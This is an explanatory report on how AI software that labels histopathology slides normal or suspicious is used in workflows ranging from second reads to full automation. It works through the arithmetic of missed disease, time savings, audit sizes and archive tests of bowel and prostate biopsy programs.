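# Triage, screening and full automation in AI-assisted slide review: how each workflow changes what the pathologist sees

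## How pathologists read slides and where AI can enter

In histopathology, doctors diagnose disease by examining thin slices of tissue under magnification. When a gastroenterologist samples the bowel lining during a colonoscopy, or a urologist takes needle cores from a prostate, the tissue goes to a laboratory, where a pathologist decides whether disease is present and, if so, which one. Pathologists have done this with glass slides and a light microscope for more than a century. Many laboratories now scan the slides so that pathologists can read them on a screen, and software can also analyse the scans.

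Some software labels each slide normal or suspicious, and laboratories can use that label in different ways. A pathologist might see it only after reaching a diagnosis, as a check. The laboratory might use it to move a case up the queue, or might send out a normal result that no person has confirmed. If the software misses a patient's disease, whether anyone still has a chance to find it depends on how the laboratory uses the label.

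### One biopsy, from tissue to report

To prepare a biopsy from the large bowel, for example, laboratory staff preserve the tissue in formalin, embed it in wax, cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount them on glass. The slices are almost colourless, so staff dye them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Endoscopists often sample several sites, so one patient can have several slides. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) used a Coventry hospital archive of 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients.

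A scanner photographs each slide in small patches and stitches them into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan that a person or a program can read. The file is often 1–3 gigabytes at 40× magnification, according to Li (2026) in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*. A barcode on the glass links the image to the patient's case. Staff check the image for blur, missing tissue and stitching faults, and then the case joins a pathologist's worklist.

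Pathologists first look over the whole section at low magnification to find the areas that deserve attention, then zoom in to study them. *An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy* describes this learned routine in detail. Zarella, McClintock and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and digital pathology*, explain the movement between magnifications as a trade-off, since seeing more detail means seeing less of the tissue at once. Examining all of the tissue at high power would take far too long, so the low-power pass largely determines what gets a closer look, and pathologists can miss something at this stage.

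*Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, a pilot study of seven pathologists reading breast biopsies, found that the less expert readers were more likely to fixate on, and return to, areas that were eye-catching but irrelevant to the diagnosis. These return visits poorly predicted which readers would get the diagnosis wrong, and the sample was very small. Some AI tools lay a coloured heat map over the slide, which also draws the eye, whether or not that helps the pathologist.

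A pathologist can call a slide abnormal after finding one convincing patch of disease, but to call it normal, they have to be satisfied that no such patch exists anywhere on it.

If the H&E slide leaves doubt, the pathologist can ask for further slices from deeper in the block, or for immunohistochemistry (IHC), an extra stain in which antibodies mark a particular protein. In *Number of intraepithelial lymphocytes and presence of a subepithelial band* (2024), IHC for CD3, a protein on certain immune cells, revealed more of these cells in healthy bowel lining than H&E did, and an image-analysis program counted more still. The normal count therefore depends on the stain and the counting method, which complicates using software to certify slides as normal.

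The pathologist may also show a difficult slide to a colleague. Finally, he or she considers the slides alongside the endoscopist's findings and the patient's history, signs the report, and sends it to the clinician who asked for it.

### Why laboratories want relief

The UK has too few pathologists to read its slides. Requests for histopathology have grown by about 4.5% a year since 2007, according to the Royal College of Pathologists' *The pathology workforce*, a rate that doubles the workload in about sixteen years. *Review 2026* (2026), an Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS) inquiry under Lord Carter of Coles, reports a 12% vacancy rate among histopathology consultants. A medical graduate needs 8 to 10 years to reach consultant level, so no recruitment drive can fill those posts soon. Hospitals spend some of the unused salary money on outside reporting, which may now account for as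 much as 30% of histopathology work.

As a result, reports arrive late. According to IBMS, the share of NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals in England) meeting the ten-day target for histopathology fell from 14% in 2020 to 2% in the first seven months of 2025. The Royal College of Pathologists (2026), commenting on a King's Fund paper about cancer services, said that an average of 68% of tests on cancer pathways were reported within ten days, against a target of 98%.

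In its 2025 census, 60% of consultants regularly worked beyond their contracted hours and 54% of respondents lacked the time to finish their daily tasks, the Royal College of Pathologists (2025) told the NHS in evidence on its workforce plan. These figures cover all pathology specialties, not just histopathology. Of the 9,539 people invited to take part, 31% responded, and it is hard to know whether the most overworked were more or less likely to answer.

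England's National Cancer Plan, published in February 2026, sets aside £604 million for digital diagnostics, including digital pathology, and £96 million to automate histopathology. The government estimates that digital pathology and automation together could raise productivity by up to 21%. In its briefing on the plan, the Royal College of Pathologists says it would like to see that figure tested in real use. IBMS advises against treating AI as a near-term fix for staff shortages. In a statement from the Royal College of Pathologists (2026), Adrian Bateman, who chairs its cellular pathology committee, said that vacancies and retirements would probably affect waiting times more than any other factor, including new software.

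Software that recognises normal tissue is appealing because pathologists see so much of it. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that large bowel biopsies make up 10% of all tissue requests in UK laboratories and that 30–40% of them are normal. The share varies with the organ and the unit counted. In *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* (2025), about 74% of 6,245 biopsies from the first part of the small bowel were normal. In the Coventry archive, 58% of large bowel slides were normal. This is higher than Jia and colleagues' estimate, perhaps because a patient with disease at one site often has healthy samples from others.

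Jia and colleagues estimate that normal large bowel biopsies make up 3–4% of a laboratory's requests. Pathologists probably read these fastest, so the share of hours saved would be smaller than the share of cases.

### How software turns an image into a label

A whole-slide image is too big for most programs to process in one piece, so they cut it into tiles, sometimes thousands of them, analyse each tile and combine the results into one for the slide. Zarella and colleagues point out that tiling involves the same trade-off pathologists face, because low-resolution tiles cover enough ground to show how the tissue is organised, high-resolution tiles show the cells, and getting both at once remains difficult.

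Developers train these programs on slides that pathologists have already diagnosed. Deep learning extracts the useful visual patterns from the pixels during training, so nobody has to specify them beforehand. Some developers now start from a foundation model, a network that others have trained on millions of tiles from many kinds of tissue, and adapt it to their own task with relatively few labelled slides.

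*Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (Graham, Minhas, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) presents IGUANA, a program for large bowel biopsies. IGUANA locates the glands in the tissue and measures 25 features, including the shape of the glands, the look of their nuclei and the density of cells between glands. It then treats the slide as a network of linked glands and classifies that network. Pathologists look at much the same features, so they can follow the reasons for a result more easily.

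The AI program gives each slide a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the evidence of abnormality. Slides that score above a chosen threshold are labeled "suspicious", and those below it "normal". Lowering the threshold catches more diseased slides but also raises more false alarms on healthy ones. The laboratory or the manufacturer can adjust the threshold without changing the rest of the program.

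Three measures describe how accurate the software's labels are. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal slides that the software flags. Specificity is the share of normal slides that it labels normal. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of slides labelled normal that really are normal.

In Evans and colleagues' figures for IGUANA, 42% of 5,054 slides were abnormal, and the software labelled 220 of these normal. These false negatives put sensitivity at about 90%. The software also flagged 116 normal slides as suspicious (false positives), for a specificity of about 96%. The negative predictive value (NPV) works out at roughly 93%, so about 7 in every 100 "normal" labels were wrong. NPV depends on how common disease is, so the same sensitivity and specificity would give a higher NPV among duodenal biopsies, because fewer of them are diseased.

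A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if developers have calibrated the output, and Jia and colleagues note that neural networks tend towards overconfidence. Differences in staining and scanning can also make a program less accurate, although Zarella and colleagues observe that pathologists hardly notice these differences.

### Six arrangements

The table lists the uses of such a label in order of how much leaves human view.

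| Arrangement | What the pathologist sees, and when | What happens to a diseased slide that the software labels normal |
|---|---|---|
| Second read | Every slide, at first without the AI output. The output appears once the pathologist has a diagnosis, which he or she may then revise. | The pathologist has already looked at it unaided. The disease goes unreported if the pathologist missed it too, or gives up a correct finding on seeing "normal". |
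| Concurrent read | Every slide, with the AI output on screen from the start. | The pathologist looks at it with "normal" in view and may search less closely. |
| Prioritisation | Every slide, in an order that AI sets. | It waits near the back of the queue, and a pathologist reads it late. |
| Triage | Every slide still gets a human reader, but the AI output determines the urgency, the choice of reader or the extra tests. | It takes the low-risk route, which may be slower or lack the specialist or the extra stain it needed. A person still reads it. |
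| Rule-out screening | Only the slides that the software flags. | Nobody opens it. |
| Full automation | Nothing. | Nobody opens it, and the clinician receives a normal report. |

Second and concurrent reads differ only in timing, but the timing affects how independent the pathologist's opinion is. In a second read, which Jia and colleagues call the sequential workflow, the pathologist forms an opinion before seeing the software's output. This adds work to the usual read. A concurrent read can save time because the output can guide the pathologist's search, but it can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output over one's own correct judgement. Jia and colleagues doubt that having a human check every case is as effective a safeguard as people assume. They cite evidence that AI advice can anchor clinicians to a diagnosis, and find little evidence that supportive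 tools improve overall performance.

Prioritisation changes the order in which cases are read, but a pathologist still reads every slide. The order can reveal the software's output even if the software displays nothing. A pathologist who knows that suspicious cases come first can guess that the software rated the last ones less suspicious.

In the table, the consequences of a false negative change most between triage and rule-out screening. In the workflows down to triage, a false negative means lost time or attention, and a pathologist may still catch it. In rule-out screening, the missed disease is found only in some other way, such as through a second biopsy from the same patient, a clinician who distrusts the result, or symptoms that persist. When the software labels every slide in a case normal, the laboratory can issue an AI-only report, which reaches the clinician without anyone having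 read the slides. In a mixed case, the pathologist reads the flagged slides and signs the report without anyone having opened the others.

Full automation extends AI-only reports to abnormal cases, which makes false positives more dangerous. In rule-out screening, a false alarm sends a healthy slide to a pathologist, who loses a few minutes correcting it, which is why Evans and colleagues concentrated on false negatives. Under full automation, nobody corrects the false alarm either, and a patient could receive treatment for a disease they don't have.

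### What authors mean by "screening" and "triage"

The literature uses "screening" and "triage" loosely. Evans and colleagues call IGUANA a screening tool, meaning software that would issue normal reports with no pathologist involved. *Number of intraepithelial lymphocytes and presence of a subepithelial band* uses "primary screening" for a workflow in which a pathologist verifies each result, and treats automatic sign-out of normal biopsies as a separate, more distant aim. Li classes programs that point out small cancer deposits in lymph nodes to a pathologist as "screening and detection", and elsewhere lists triage and "pre-screening" side by side without defining either. In cancer medicine more widely, the words describe patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis* (Hunter, Hindocha and Lee, 2022) uses "screening" for people without symptoms and "triage" for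 people who have them.

From here on, "rule-out screening" means that nobody opens the slides labelled normal, and "triage" means that a person reads every case, but by different routes. "Screening" alone has its public-health meaning of a programme that tests people who have no symptoms, as in cervical screening. Where an author uses "screening tool" for something that works as a concurrent read, this report uses "concurrent read".

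### The same software in different roles

None of the six arrangements requires its own algorithm. Zarella and colleagues give the example of a program that finds and grades cancer. The same program can pick out cases for review, guide the pathologist during the reading, or provide a second opinion afterwards.

IGUANA labelled 220 diseased slides normal. Its sensitivity would be about 90% in any of the three workflows, but the consequences of these errors would differ. A pathologist had recognised the abnormality on each slide, since Evans and colleagues judged the software against pathologists' diagnoses. With IGUANA as a second read, the pathologist would have made the right diagnosis before seeing the "normal" label, and the harm would depend on how often he or she then deferred to the software. With prioritisation, the 220 slides would have waited longer. With rule-out screening, nobody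 would have opened them.

The best threshold also depends on the AI's role. For rule-out screening, a laboratory would want a low threshold and would accept many false alarms to keep misses few. In a second read, each alarm interrupts a pathologist who has already finished the case, so the same threshold could be irritating enough that pathologists stop paying attention to the alarms.

A laboratory can run one program in several roles at once. Jia and colleagues outline this for COBIx, a large bowel tool that grew out of the IGUANA work. High-confidence normal results could go out as AI-only reports, provided the endoscopist had also seen nothing abnormal. High-confidence abnormal results would appear next to the slide while a pathologist read it. Slides with low-confidence results would go to a pathologist, who could ask to see the output or ignore it.

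A single accuracy figure for COBIx would not be enough to judge whether that scheme was safe. The safety of the AI-only route depends on the NPV among the cases assigned to it, while that of the other two depends on what pathologists do with the output. Zarella and colleagues want laboratories to validate each intended use separately, and to test the pathologist working with the software instead of the software alone, because pathologists may read slides differently when they use it.

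## The arithmetic of leaving slides unread

Suppose a laboratory uses rule-out screening on 1,000 large bowel slides, so its pathologists open only those the software flags. As in the Coventry archive, 42% of the slides are abnormal. The laboratory sets the threshold low enough for a sensitivity of 99%, which leaves a specificity of 54%, close to what Graham and colleagues reported for IGUANA.

Of the 420 abnormal slides, the software flags about 416 and labels the other 4 normal. Of the 580 normal slides, it labels about 313 normal and flags 267 by mistake. About 317 slides therefore go unread, 4 of them abnormal, which gives an NPV of 98.7%. Pathologists read the remaining 683 slides, and 61% of those are abnormal, up from 42% in the original pile. This increase may affect how they read.

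### When disease is rare

The same software gives different results in a clinic where only 5% of slides are abnormal.

| Per 1,000 slides | 42% abnormal | 5% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal slides | 420 | 50 |
| Abnormal slides that go unread | 4 | 0.5 |
| Normal slides that go unread | 313 | 513 |
| NPV | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Abnormal share of the slides still read | 61% | 10% |

The NPV is higher in the second clinic because a smaller share of its slides are abnormal to begin with. In both clinics, a "normal" label multiplies the odds of disease by the miss rate divided by the specificity, here 0.01/0.54, or 1/54. In the first clinic, which has 420 abnormal slides and 580 normal ones, the odds fall from 0.72 to about 0.013. In the second, which has 50 abnormal slides and 950 normal ones, they fall from about 0.053 to about 0.001.

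A high negative predictive value (NPV) is easy to get when disease is rare. If 5% of slides are abnormal, a program that labeled every slide normal would have an NPV of 95%.

Chest X-rays show how large this effect can be. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that picks out normal films without a radiologist. In a Danish hospital study, where 72% of films were abnormal, the software had a sensitivity of 99.1%, yet 10 of the 130 films it cleared were abnormal (1 in 13). At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, where only 1.5% of films were abnormal, sensitivity was lower, at 96.2%, but only 749 of the 936,252 films cleared were abnormal (about 1 in 1,250). Vasilev and colleagues calculated the Emirati counts from published percentages. A "normal" label cut the odds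 of disease 31-fold in Denmark and 19-fold in the Emirates, but the NPV was much higher in the Emirates because so few films there were abnormal to begin with.

In both columns of the table, 1% of abnormal slides go unread, but the share of unread slides that are abnormal is 1.3% in the first column and 0.1% in the second. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, recommend measuring both rates whenever software releases cases without review, because overall accuracy can conceal them. They studied a group of lung cancer patients, about 23% of whom had the event that the software was meant to predict. The software used conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will include the true one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Because the errors could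 all fall on the patients who had the event, a 90% guarantee for the whole group is only a 56% guarantee for those patients.

The event was rarer in this group than among the patients used to develop the software, so Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for the lower rate. Fewer cases then needed review, but some of the extra patients released without review had the event. A laboratory that moved software from a clinic with 42% prevalence to one with 5% and made the same adjustment could easily mistake the lighter workload for an improvement.

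The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change. They may not, because a clinic with little disease may also see milder disease, which is harder to detect.

### Slides removed and hours saved

When 42% of slides are abnormal, the laboratory removes 54% of its normal slides and 32% of all its slides. The share of all slides removed is roughly the specificity multiplied by the share that are normal, so it rises to 51% in the clinic where 5% are abnormal. Graham and colleagues describe the 32% of Coventry slides that IGUANA could remove as a 32% time saving, but this is true only if normal and abnormal slides take equally long to read.

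Suppose instead that a normal slide takes one unit of time and an abnormal slide takes three. The full set then takes 580 + (3 × 420) = 1,840 units. The unread slides would have taken about 326 of these, so removing 32% of the slides saves 18% of the time.

Measured times for prostate biopsies come fairly close to that assumption. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, Eloy, Marques and colleagues (2023) timed four pathologists on 105 slides from 41 men, starting when they opened the image and stopping when they finished the report. The median was 100.5 seconds for a slide without cancer and 253.5 seconds for one with cancer, about 2.5 times as long. At those speeds, the 1,000 bowel slides would take about 46 hours to read, and leaving 317 unread would save about 9 hours, or 20%.

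This calculation treats medians as averages. The prostate slides were probably harder than usual, since the laboratory had used IHC on all of them at the original diagnosis. Pathologists also have to grade and measure prostate cancers, which they don't have to do for many bowel abnormalities.

The same pathologists later reread the slides with Paige Prostate, a program that marks suspected cancer, as a concurrent read. The medians fell to 82 and 206 seconds. On the 1,000 bowel slides, that would save about 19% of the time, almost as much as rule-out screening, with every slide still read. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the slides, because the pathologists always did the unaided reading first. In the 5% clinic, rule-out screening saves about 48% of the time, much more than concurrent reading would. On these figures, a laboratory that sees a lot of disease would save very little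 extra time by accepting the risk of unread slides.

In some tasks, negative slides take longer to read. *A New Artificial Intelligence-Based Method for Identifying Mycobacterium Tuberculosis in Ziehl–Neelsen Stain* reports that every pathologist who searched slides for tuberculosis bacteria spent longest on the ones they judged negative, probably because only a negative answer requires searching the whole slide.

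If bowel slides behaved this way, removing 32% of them would save more than 32% of the time. They probably behave more like prostate slides, because a pathologist who finds inflammation in the bowel still has to work out what kind it is.

Published time savings often rest on the assumption that all slides take equally long to read. In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tested Paige Prostate on 579 biopsy parts (each the tissue from one region of the prostate) from 100 men in Brazil. They estimated that leaving unread the 379 parts the program labelled benign would cut diagnostic time by 65.5%. This equals the share of parts labelled benign because the estimate gave every part the same reading time. With the 2.5-fold difference in reading time that Eloy and colleagues measured, the saving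 would be about 45%.

Two pathologists in the Brazilian study took a median of 98 seconds per slide under the microscope and 122 seconds on screen. At those speeds, a laboratory that gave up its microscopes to use the software would have to cut its on-screen reading time by about 20% to match the microscope.

### From slides to patients

Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues (2023) note in *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* that a patient typically has one to five bowel specimens, and sometimes more than ten, but the clinician acts on one report covering them all. Their software, at a hospital in Taunton, gave each case the most serious label found on any of its slides, so one correct flag was enough to catch a case even if the software missed disease on another slide. Sensitivity for tumours, polyps that could become cancer, and inflammation was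 88% per specimen and 95% per case.

If a patient has disease on two slides and the software misses 1% of abnormal slides at random, the chance of missing both is 1 in 10,000. In practice misses cluster, since inflammation too mild to detect on one slide may be just as mild on the next. Evans and colleagues traced the 220 slides that IGUANA missed to 164 patients. Those misses represent 4.4% of all slides, 10.4% of abnormal slides and 7.9% of patients, so readers need to know the denominator behind a reported miss rate. In 40 instances, other biopsies from the same patient revealed the abnormality.

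If only one slide in a case shows disease, a second slide doesn't give the software another chance to detect it. A second slide may not help a patient with two diseases either. If the software flags a harmless polyp on one slide but misses a cancer on another, a pathologist who opens only the flagged slide will report the polyp and miss the cancer. The laboratory can prevent this by having the pathologist read every slide in a case whenever the software flags any of them.

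That rule adds work, because one false alarm sends all of a healthy patient's slides to a pathologist. If false alarms were random, then at 54% specificity a patient with three normal slides would have a 16% chance that all were cleared, and a patient with five would have a 5% chance. False alarms also cluster within patients, so the true figures are probably higher. In the study by da Silva and colleagues, specificity was 93% per part, and most men had six parts. Random false alarms would have left about 66% of the cancer-free men with no flags, but the actual figure was 78%.

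The program cleared 65% of the parts, but only 39 of the 100 men had every part cleared. It missed cancer in one part from each of two men but correctly flagged another part from both, so it missed no patient with cancer. A laboratory that wants this protection should therefore expect to send out far fewer AI-only reports than it would predict from the slide count.

### How much zero misses can prove

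None of those 39 men had cancer, so the patient-level NPV in the study was 100%. With so few men, though, the true figure could be a good deal lower.

If the true miss rate among cleared cases is p, the chance of checking n of them and finding no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the true rate were above 3/n, the check would find at least one miss more than 95% of the time, so finding none makes 3/n a reasonable upper limit. This is the rule of three, which researchers use for side effects that never occurred in a trial. It has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety.

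For 39 men, the limit is 3/39, or about 8%. Da Silva and colleagues calculated a slightly wider interval, in which the NPV could be as low as 91%. The same rule puts a limit on sensitivity if n is the number of diseased patients. The program missed none of the 50 men with cancer, so it could still miss up to 6% of such men.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using the rule only for samples of more than 30 and considering how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. For slides, that means considering how carefully someone checked the ones labelled normal. A hurried check could find no misses because the pathologist overlooked the same disease as the software.

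Setting a threshold also takes many abnormal slides. With Li and colleagues' conformal method, a laboratory would need at least 99 abnormal slides to set a threshold that guarantees 99% sensitivity, and a separate set to test it. In the 5% clinic, collecting the first 99 would mean reading about 2,000 slides. Li and colleagues had too few patients with events, and when they set a separate threshold for that group, the software sent almost everyone back for human review.

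### Errors that nobody sees

When pathologists read every slide, they can correct the software as they go, but slides left unread produce no corrections. In Taunton, a pathologist could relabel a wrongly classified tile in about five seconds, and Mayall and colleagues added the corrections to the training set every few weeks.

The errors that pathologists see are a biased sample of the software's errors. In the 42% example, they would see all 267 false alarms and none of the 4 misses. They might reasonably conclude that the software was too cautious and ask for a higher threshold, which would produce more misses.

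A fault could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a new scanner lowers sensitivity from 99% to 90%. The number of missed slides rises from 4 to 42, while the number sent to pathologists falls from 683 to 645. Staff would see a slightly lighter workload and could attribute it to healthier patients.

Researchers call this a selective labels problem: they learn the true answer only for the cases that someone chose to examine. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how badly it can mislead a program. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.74–0.77 at predicting which tested patients would need a blocked artery treated. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38–0.48 at predicting serious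 heart events within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. (The second outcome is only a rough substitute for missed disease.)

Schubert and colleagues trace the reversal to how doctors choose patients for testing. Someone with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore correlate with disease, and a model trained on these patients learns that correlation.

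The same thing could happen with biopsies. If pathologists open slides the software called normal only when the endoscopist saw something suspicious, those slides will contain more disease than the ones left unread. A miss rate calculated from them would be too high, and software retrained on them could learn to overestimate how often healthy-looking tissue is diseased.

A random audit avoids this bias. The laboratory randomly selects some of the slides labelled normal and has a pathologist read them, much as cervical screening laboratories have rescreened negative smears. Mixing the audit slides into the ordinary worklist would help guard against automation bias.

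The rule of three gives the required audit size if the audit finds no misses. Each miss found increases the required size.

| Misses found in the audit | Slides needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Slides needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

These numbers count only slides the software labelled normal. In the 42% example, a laboratory that audited one in ten of them would check about 32 for every 1,000 slides it processed. It would have to process about 9,500 slides, nearly twice the number in the Coventry archive, to audit 300, and about 95,000 to audit 3,000. Auditing a larger share would reach these totals sooner but use up more of the time saved.

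The software must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. In the 42% example, 1.3% of unread slides are abnormal, so an audit of 300 would find about 4 misses on average and would have only a 2% chance of finding none. In the 5% clinic, the true rate is just under 0.1%, so an audit of 300 would have a 75% chance of finding no misses, a result that would show the rate is below 1%. But an audit of 3,000 would have only about a 5% chance of finding none, even though the software narrowly meets the 0.1% limit.

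A 1% limit is too loose for the 5% clinic. One percent of the unread slides is about 5 slides per 1,000, and pathologists find disease on about 50, so software that just met the limit could be missing nearly one abnormal slide in ten. In the 42% clinic, the same limit allows about 3 misses against 416 abnormal slides found, or less than 1%. Clinics where disease is rarer therefore need a stricter limit and a longer audit.

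Few manufacturers seem to plan any checks once their software is in use. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. They want developers to work on statistical tests that can detect a failing program from a few checked cases.

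## Tests of software on archived slides

The sensitivity and specificity in the worked examples above came from archived slides, as most such figures do. Researchers take slides that pathologists reported years ago, run the software on scans of them and compare the software's label for each slide with the recorded diagnosis. They can then count how many slides a pathologist could have skipped and how many of those were diseased.

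Tests on archived slides are cheap, and they put no patient at risk because pathologists reported the diagnoses long ago. They can also use a decade of slides, including diseases that a hospital sees once a year.

Nobody in these tests acts on the software's label, so the share of slides that "could have gone unread" assumes that pathologists would leave those slides unread and read the rest exactly as before. The tests also cover only the slides that researchers chose to keep, and they compare the software's labels with diagnoses that are sometimes wrong.

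### IGUANA at four sites

Graham and colleagues tested IGUANA on the 5,054 Coventry slides by cross-validation. They split the slides into three parts and rotated which were used for training, so that each version of the program was tested on slides it had not been trained on. They then tested it on 1,537 slides from two other English hospital trusts and a laboratory in Portugal.

Studies of archived slides report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software scores a random abnormal slide higher than a random normal one. A perfect AUC is 1. IGUANA's was 0.978 in Coventry and between 0.957 and 0.979 elsewhere. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, but rule-out screening uses only very cautious ones. In Coventry, IGUANA cleared 79% of normal slides at 97% sensitivity, 67% at 98% and 54% at 99%. The other three sites averaged nearly the same, at 75%, 67% and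 55%.

The share of all slides removed varied much more.

| Site | Slides | AUC | All slides removed at 97% sensitivity | All slides removed at 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry | 5,054 | 0.978 | 44% | 32% |
| South Warwickshire | 257 | 0.965 | 46% | 31% |
| East Suffolk and North Essex | 148 | 0.957 | 30% | 17% |
| IMP Diagnostics, Portugal | 1,132 | 0.979 | 19% | 13% |

IGUANA separated normal from abnormal slides best in Portugal but removed the fewest slides there, probably because the Portuguese set contained few normal slides. If specificity there was close to the average for the outside sites, only about a quarter of the slides were normal, compared with 58% in Coventry. Across the three outside sites, IGUANA would have removed about 250 of 1,537 slides, or 16%. A laboratory manager who had read only that the software removes 55% of normal slides could expect it to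 remove far more.

In Coventry, lowering the target from 99% to 97% would spare pathologists about 600 more slides, but about 42 of those (1 in 14) would be abnormal, compared with about 1 in 76 of the slides cleared at 99%. The extra slides are much more likely to be abnormal because their scores are closer to those of diseased tissue.

Researchers can choose a threshold that gives exactly 99% sensitivity on a set of slides only if they already know which slides are abnormal. A working laboratory must fix its threshold in advance, using old slides, and the sensitivity on new ones could be higher or lower. The East Suffolk and North Essex set had only 148 slides, so 99% sensitivity there means missing about one, and a single unusual slide could change the threshold a lot. Even in Coventry, specificity at 99% sensitivity had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across the test rounds,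 compared with 4 points at 97% sensitivity.

Graham and colleagues consider 99% a reasonable target because pathologists often disagree about conditions such as mild inflammation. Some of the remaining 1% may be slides that another pathologist would have called normal.

They found only minor differences in accuracy by sex, age, ethnicity and the part of the bowel sampled. They also fed IGUANA's gland measurements into a random forest, a much simpler and older kind of program, which did nearly as well. IGUANA's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from the measurements and less from the network that combines them.

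### The slides that researchers leave out

*Development and validation of artificial intelligence-based prescreening of large-bowel biopsies* (Bilal, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program, CAIMAN, which largely the same team built from the same Coventry slides. They trained it directly on low-magnification image tiles instead of gland measurements, using only the diagnosis for each whole slide. CAIMAN classifies slides as typical, neoplastic (containing a new growth, benign or malignant) or abnormal in some other way, which mostly means inflamed.

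At 99% sensitivity, CAIMAN cleared 56% of normal Coventry slides and IGUANA cleared 54%. The difference is well within the variation between test rounds, so neither program is clearly better. Although their methods are very different, both may be limited by the same group of slides, whose abnormalities are too faint for any method to distinguish reliably from normal tissue.

Inflammation probably accounts for much of that group. CAIMAN's AUC was 0.993 for neoplastic slides and 0.966 for inflamed ones. Even a small difference like this can matter in rule-out screening, because the errors come from the lowest-scoring abnormal slides, and a few hard cases can require a lower threshold for all slides.

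Bilal and colleagues removed some hard cases before testing. They excluded slides with slight abnormalities of no medical importance, including some with spirochaetosis (bacteria coating the bowel lining) and melanosis (a harmless brown pigment). They also dropped slides that were badly out of focus and images with fewer than four usable tiles of tissue.

A live laboratory would receive all of these. Blurred or nearly empty images would mainly add to the workload, since the software could pass them to a pathologist if it recognises them. Slides with trivial abnormalities are more troublesome because they fall on the boundary between the two labels, and somebody has to decide whether clearing one is an error. Leaving these slides out makes the normal and abnormal groups look more distinct than they are, so the measured specificity is probably somewhat higher than it would be in ordinary use.

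The labels were better than those in many archive studies. Two pathologists reviewed the Coventry slides, and a third helped settle disagreements, so CAIMAN's measured accuracy did not depend on matching one pathologist's routine report from years earlier.

### When "no review" includes adenomas

IGUANA and CAIMAN are designed to clear only normal tissue. In *Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence* (March 2026), Julbø, Henriksen and colleagues describe POLARIS, a program for bowel polyps that also clears some adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. It sorts slides into five classes of rising cancer risk and then into two groups, one for a pathologist to read and one that needs no review. The no-review group contains normal tissue and tubular adenomas with low-grade dysplasia, meaning that their cells are only mildly disordered.

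More than half of all polyp diagnoses are tubular adenomas without high-grade dysplasia, according to Oslo University Hospital's *Polyp classification*, a description of the project behind POLARIS. Software that cleared only normal tissue would leave pathologists to review most of the polyps. The endoscopist has already removed such an adenoma by the time it reaches the laboratory, and the patient needs no further treatment for it.

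Julbø and colleagues developed POLARIS on 15,079 slides from 2,993 people in the UK's bowel cancer screening programme, then tested it on 10,842 slides from a hospital in Cheltenham. POLARIS sent 98.94% of polyps with high-grade dysplasia or cancer to a pathologist (95% confidence interval 96.92% to 99.78%), which is consistent with about 3 misses among 283 polyps. It also placed 83% of the normal slides and low-grade tubular adenomas in the group that no pathologist would review.

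Oslo University Hospital's project plan set an absolute requirement that no high-risk polyp be classed as low-risk. POLARIS met this requirement on the slides used to tune it, where it caught every high-grade polyp and cancer, but not in Cheltenham. The hospital had also planned to let pathologists skip hyperplastic polyps, another low-risk kind, but POLARIS still sends those for review.

The 98.94% figure covers only the most dangerous polyps. POLARIS also has to send intermediate kinds to a pathologist, and it does this less well. Julbø and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 86.65% for the two-way split. If that is the usual average of sensitivity and specificity, the sensitivity for all polyps meant for review was about 90%. Roughly 1 in 10 of those polyps would then have gone unread, although very few of the unread ones would have contained high-grade dysplasia or cancer.

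The scanner also affected the results. When Julbø and colleagues compared scans of the same slides from two makes of scanner, POLARIS gave both scans the same class 97.9% of the time.

With adenomas in the no-review group, the software's "benign" label covers abnormal tissue as well as normal tissue. A low-grade adenoma isn't cancer, but the clinician still needs to know whether the tissue was normal or an adenoma, because the type of polyp helps determine how soon the patient should have another colonoscopy. If no pathologist opens the slide, the software has to supply that diagnosis. POLARIS would then be producing AI-only reports on abnormal tissue, which goes beyond rule-out screening and amounts to full automation for one common disease.

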